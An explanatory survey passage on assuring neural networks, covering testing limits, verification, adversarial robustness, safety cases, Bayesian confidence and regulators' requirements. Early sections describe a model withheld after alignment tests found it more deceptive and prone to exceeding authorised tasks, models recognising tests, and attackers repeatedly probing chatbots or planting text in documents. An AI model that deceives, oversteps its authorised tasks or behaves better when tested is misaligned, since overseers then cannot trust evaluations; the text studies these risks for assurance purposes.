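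A failed test is less affected by these problems. Contamination and test recognition mostly make a model look better than it is, so bad results in spite of them deserve attention. (An artificial test can also provoke behaviour that would never occur in use, so a failure still needs investigation.)

Test failures can stop a model's release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

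No verifier could have supplied this evidence, because nobody has a formal definition of deception for it to check. OpenAI needed neither such a definition nor a coverage criterion, because enough bad results are sufficient grounds for not releasing a model. Contamination and test recognition are most harmful when a developer decides to release a model, because that decision requires inferring good behaviour in use from good test results. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the best score in *Humanity's First Exam*, but questions about coffee mugs and neon signs can't show whether it is less deceptive.

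### What replaces the perturbation ball

An attacker who writes to a chatbot has no reason to stay close to any particular text. Researchers therefore describe the attacker by what they can do, rather than by how far they can move an input:

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Every pixel | The user's messages, or only a document or web page that the model reads |
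| What limits the attacker | A maximum change of ε per pixel | Number of attempts, time, money and knowledge of the model |
| What counts as success | A wrong class | Forbidden information or an unauthorised action |
| Who decides | The label | A person, a set of rules or another model |

Some work on text bounds the set of inputs by allowing each word to be replaced only by one of a few synonyms. With five synonyms for each of 20 words, this gives 6^20, or about 4 × 10^15, texts. That is too many to try one by one, but a verifier can enclose their embeddings in boxes and propagate the boxes through the model. A proof for such a set is useful if the concern is ordinary variation in how people write. It offers little protection against an attacker, who can also insert, delete and reorder words, or write something completely different.

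Without a ball there is no safe radius, so the natural measure of robustness is how much effort a successful attack takes. The number of attempts matters especially, because the output is random. If a harmful request succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, which is all the attacker needs. *Humanity's First Exam* deals with the reverse situation, in which a user who depends on the model needs every answer to be right. A single average success rate measures neither the attacker's chance of at least one success nor the user's chance of getting only right answers.

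In recent evaluations, language model defences that stop known attacks usually do much worse against an attacker who studies them and adapts, which broadly matches earlier work on images. A developer can report that a team with a stated level of access and amount of time failed to break a model. Like robust accuracy, this result is only an upper bound on robustness, and a better-funded team may lower that bound.

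## How evidence is combined into a safety argument

A regulator has to decide whether a product may go into service, and none of the four strands provides enough evidence for that decision alone. Engineers in safety-critical industries therefore write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Some countries require one by regulation, as the UK does for nuclear energy (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*).

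### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the network fails on fewer than one scene in 10,000". An argument is the reasoning that leads from smaller claims to a larger one. Evidence, such as a test report or a proof, supports the smallest claims directly. Assumptions are premises taken for granted in the argument, and a careful writer states and justifies them. Engineers usually draw these parts as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

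Suppose a carmaker wants to use a camera network to detect pedestrians for automatic emergency braking. The main claim is that the network is safe enough for this purpose in daylight, on dry city streets, below 50 km/h. A failure is a missed pedestrian or an alarm when nobody is there. The safety case might look like this:

| Premise | Possible evidence | Strand that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A failure rate below one scene in 10,000 makes the car safe enough | Accident data, hazard analysis, brake tests | None |
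| The network achieves this rate on scenes like the test scenes | 30,000 random scenes without a failure | Testing |
| The test scenes are like those the car will meet | Records of where and when people drive | None |
| The test labels are right | A second team of labellers | None |
| Slight changes in pixel values don't cause failures | Proofs for balls around sample pictures | Verification |
| People can't easily fool the network | Attacks by an independent team | Adversarial robustness |
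| The network responds to people and not to what usually surrounds them, such as crossings | Explanations, checked by editing the pictures | Interpretability |
| The car notices rain, darkness and other conditions outside the claim | Trials of a monitor | None reliably |

The figure of 30,000 scenes comes from the 3/n bound, which is of little use unless the scenes are representative and the labels are correct. The testing evidence therefore depends on two assumptions that no strand of evidence supports.

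The first premise connects the network to actual harm. To find a tolerable failure rate, Dong and colleagues work down from the accidents to be avoided. A team goes through each part of the system with guide words such as "too late" or "wrong value" and asks what each deviation would cause. Engineers then arrange the answers in a fault tree, which combines the probabilities of component failures through "and" and "or" gates. In their example, an underwater robot misclassifies an object, plans a bad path and comes too close to equipment it is inspecting. Someone must still choose an acceptable accident rate. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the robot with human divers and remote operators, but data on how well those people perform may be lacking.

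Fault trees can also mislead if they assume that failures are independent. If the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But both may miss a person half hidden behind a van, so the actual rate could be higher. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) describe deriving a target for each channel as an open challenge when hard cases can affect both.

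Small doubts about individual premises also add up. If the argument depends on all eight premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all are true could be as low as 60%.

### From tests and proofs to a degree of confidence

Zhao and colleagues propose a way to combine evidence from development with evidence from tests and operation. Engineers first state how confident they are that the failure rate is below some value. They then update this confidence as the network handles new inputs.

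Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has good grounds for assigning them all. Choosing a distribution for convenience can make the result too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. Its result is the worst that any distribution consistent with that belief would give.

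Suppose the requirement is one failure in 1,000. The worst distribution puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000, and the other 10% just above one in 1,000, where the network is unacceptable but failures are still rare enough for tests to miss. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the network meets the requirement is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − r)^n]

where θ is the initial confidence, ε is the rate it refers to and r is the required rate. With 3,000 tests this gives 99.3%. If the initial confidence is 50%, the result is 94%, and if it is 10%, the result is only 62%. The method protects against optimism about the shape of the distribution but not about θ.

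Verification can provide a value for ε. For the small network, the proof for the ball of radius 0.5 covers 83% of the ball of radius 0.55. If inputs are spread evenly over the larger ball, the failure rate there is at most 17%. This holds only if the verifier is correct and every input in the proved region has the same right answer, so θ must reflect any doubt about either condition. For photographs, the proved share is close to zero, so a proof would add almost nothing.

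Zhao and colleagues hope that evidence about data collection, network design and training will also contribute, but acknowledge that linking these activities to a failure rate is still an open problem. Much of θ therefore has to come from expert judgement. Published versions of the method also assume that tests are independent, that the network doesn't change and that the mix of inputs stays the same.

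They would treat interpretability similarly, by estimating how often an explanation agrees with a human's. The safety case could then include a number for interpretability, but people can agree with an explanation that doesn't reflect how the network works.

### Weighting robustness by use

Dong and colleagues give a more direct formula for reliability. They divide the input space into m small cells and estimate the probability that a random input in use is misclassified:

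λ = Op₁·λ₁ + Op₂·λ₂ + … + Opₘ·λₘ

Opᵢ, the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, comes from usage data. λᵢ, the share of that cell that the network gets wrong, usually comes from sampling the cell, though a verifier can sometimes provide it.

For the small network, two cells are enough to cover the ball of radius 0.55. The network is always right where x2 is at least 0. The strip where x2 is negative fills 4.5% of the ball, and the network is wrong on 97.7% of that strip. If inputs are spread evenly, λ is 0.045 × 0.977, or about 4.4%. If 20% of the inputs in use fall in the strip, λ rises to almost 20%, although the network and its safe radius are the same.

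The method relies on several assumptions:

1. Inputs within some distance of each other have the same right answer, and the data show what that distance is.
2. The data represent the inputs in use.
3. In a cell without data, the network does better than random guessing, so its most frequent answer there can serve as the right one.
4. Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
5. The estimates are independent of one another.
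6. For images, where only a sample of cells is practical, the sampling causes most of the uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues concede that the second may fail, because developers often collect equal numbers of examples of each class. The third is more worrying. For example, the small network answers B throughout a cell of radius 0.02 around (0.6, −0.03) that contains no data. The method therefore takes B as the right answer and records an error rate of zero, although the true rate is 100%.

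This may have affected the published results. On one artificial dataset of points in a square, the estimated λ was 0.49%, while the error on test data was 1.8%. On another, the figures were 0.83% and 8.0%. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the networks' robustness. But if the test points came from the same distribution as the inputs in use, both figures estimate the same quantity, so the large gap suggests that the method is too optimistic. The published upper bound for the first dataset, 0.4899%, also appears to omit a square root. Their formula gives about 0.88% with the variance printed beside that bound.

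Photographs would need far too many cells, so Dong and colleagues compress the images with a second network, use the compressed versions to estimate how common each kind of image is, and then test the region around each image in a sample. They also tried this on a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Adversarial training made the robot's network more robust but reduced its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that this trade-off can make a network less reliable overall.

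### AMLAS, a method for building the case

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build the safety case while developing the network. AMLAS has six stages. For the pedestrian detector they would go roughly as follows:

1. Define the network's role in the car and the safety requirements it inherits.
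2. Translate these into requirements for the network, such as the distance at which it must detect a person.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the network and justify the choice of design.
5. Verify it on data that the developers haven't used, or by proof.
6. Install it in the car, test the whole system and plan how to handle errors in use.

Each stage comes with a template for part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) counts 34 items of evidence in the full process and applies the process to a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. A simulator makes it easy to state the conditions of use exactly, but the safety case supports few conclusions about real streets unless somebody shows that simulated pedestrians are close enough to real ones.

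AMLAS makes data and labels a proper part of the argument, which the four strands do not. But according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), it covers only networks that learn from labelled data before use, and its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. Developers still have to decide how much evidence is enough, so they could fill in every template with weak evidence.

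### Can a safety case justify a decision already taken?

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may collect reasons for a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the team behind the aircraft's safety case had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, and that they should look for ways it is unsafe.

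Defenders of safety cases reply that every approval depends on some argument, and that outsiders can challenge it only if someone writes it down. Some also want writers to record and answer each reason a claim might be false before relying on the claim. Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping safety cases but making them better, shorter and more focused on risk. Zhao and colleagues expect independent assessors to check the claims, and operators to restrict a system's use until there is enough evidence.

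These replies are convincing only if the assessors are independent and can see the data. The writer of a safety argument also has unusual freedom when the system is a neural network. In the Bayesian example, the same 3,000 tests support a confidence of 62% or 99%, depending on a number that experts supply. It would help to set such numbers before testing and to publish how the conclusion changes with them.

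### What authorities ask for

Regulators and standards bodies ask for evidence from several strands, but none of the main documents sets a general pass mark for a network:

| Document | Strands | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance on machine learning | Testing, robustness and explanation, with formal proof as an option | None; the evidence should be proportionate to the risk |
| EASA and Collins Aerospace study, 2023 | Verification, supported by statistics | None |
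| ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks | Robustness, through testing and verification | None; the user chooses a target |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Mainly testing, with robustness and explanation among the relevant properties | None; the developer derives targets |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Adversarial robustness, and accuracy, which testing measures | An "appropriate" level |

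The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a framework that partly overlaps with the idea of trustworthiness as certification plus explanation, but it adds human oversight, ethics and monitoring in use. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person needs training and a realistic chance to intervene. It also suggests that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This would suit a language model that writes proofs for a separate checker.

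Most of this is still guidance or a proposal. EASA has applied its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for products that existing rules don't cover. In June 2026 EASA published a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. The comment period closed on 12 August.

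The formal rules began with a proposal in November 2025 for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. A second proposal in 2026 was to build this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025). EASA's list of recent work from September 2026 includes only the first proposal.

The planned industry standard, ED-324, is narrower. According to a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the standard's first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled data and don't change in use, and only at assurance level C or below. Aviation assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety.

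For whole functions on large aircraft, regulators conventionally expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing a network could not by itself demonstrate a rate that low. Paul, Prince and colleagues nevertheless explored level A in a July 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using a system that helps to align an aircraft with the runway. They build on three "overarching properties": the stated function is what people want, the system performs it correctly, and anything else the system does is acceptable. Establishing the first property is the specification problem, which no strand of the research solves.

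EASA and the aerospace firm Collins examined whether formal methods could provide evidence for certification. As a benchmark, they used a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings, for maintenance on the ground. EASA reports that formal methods, with statistical support, could help check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to scale better.

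The same application is a benchmark in the verification contest. Ladner and colleagues describe three convolutional ReLU networks (which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the input). They read a series of sensor measurements and output one number, the remaining life. The benchmark has three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** the estimate must stay stable when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.
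- **Monotonicity:** the estimate must move in the expected direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20%.
- **If-then:** the estimate must lie in a given range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

The first two apply only near randomly chosen test inputs. The if-then properties are closer to the ACAS Xu requirements because an engineer can judge them without first choosing an example. They are probably the most useful of the three for a safety case.

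The study also contributed to a larger research project that EASA had launched in 2022 to examine whether data are representative, whether networks generalise and how robust they are. The first question bears directly on a premise that the four strands leave unsupported. The project's test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, and inspection by camera.

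The first part of ISO/IEC 24029, from 2021, divides methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical ones. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. Both help engineers produce comparable evidence, but neither specifies an acceptable radius or failure rate for a particular product.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends existing road-vehicle standards to AI. Those standards cover hazards caused by faults and by systems that work as designed but perform too poorly. ISO/PAS 8800 covers requirements, data, testing and monitoring after sale, and calls for an explicit assurance argument, so it is closer to AMLAS than to a robustness test.

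Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where relevant, providers must address attacks such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data. Article 15 doesn't mention formal verification. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output.

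The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the EU AI Act had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act applies to aircraft through aviation law, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response.

Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions. Article 9 also requires them to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, which makes it harder to choose a threshold after seeing the results. A provider could still choose a lenient one beforehand.
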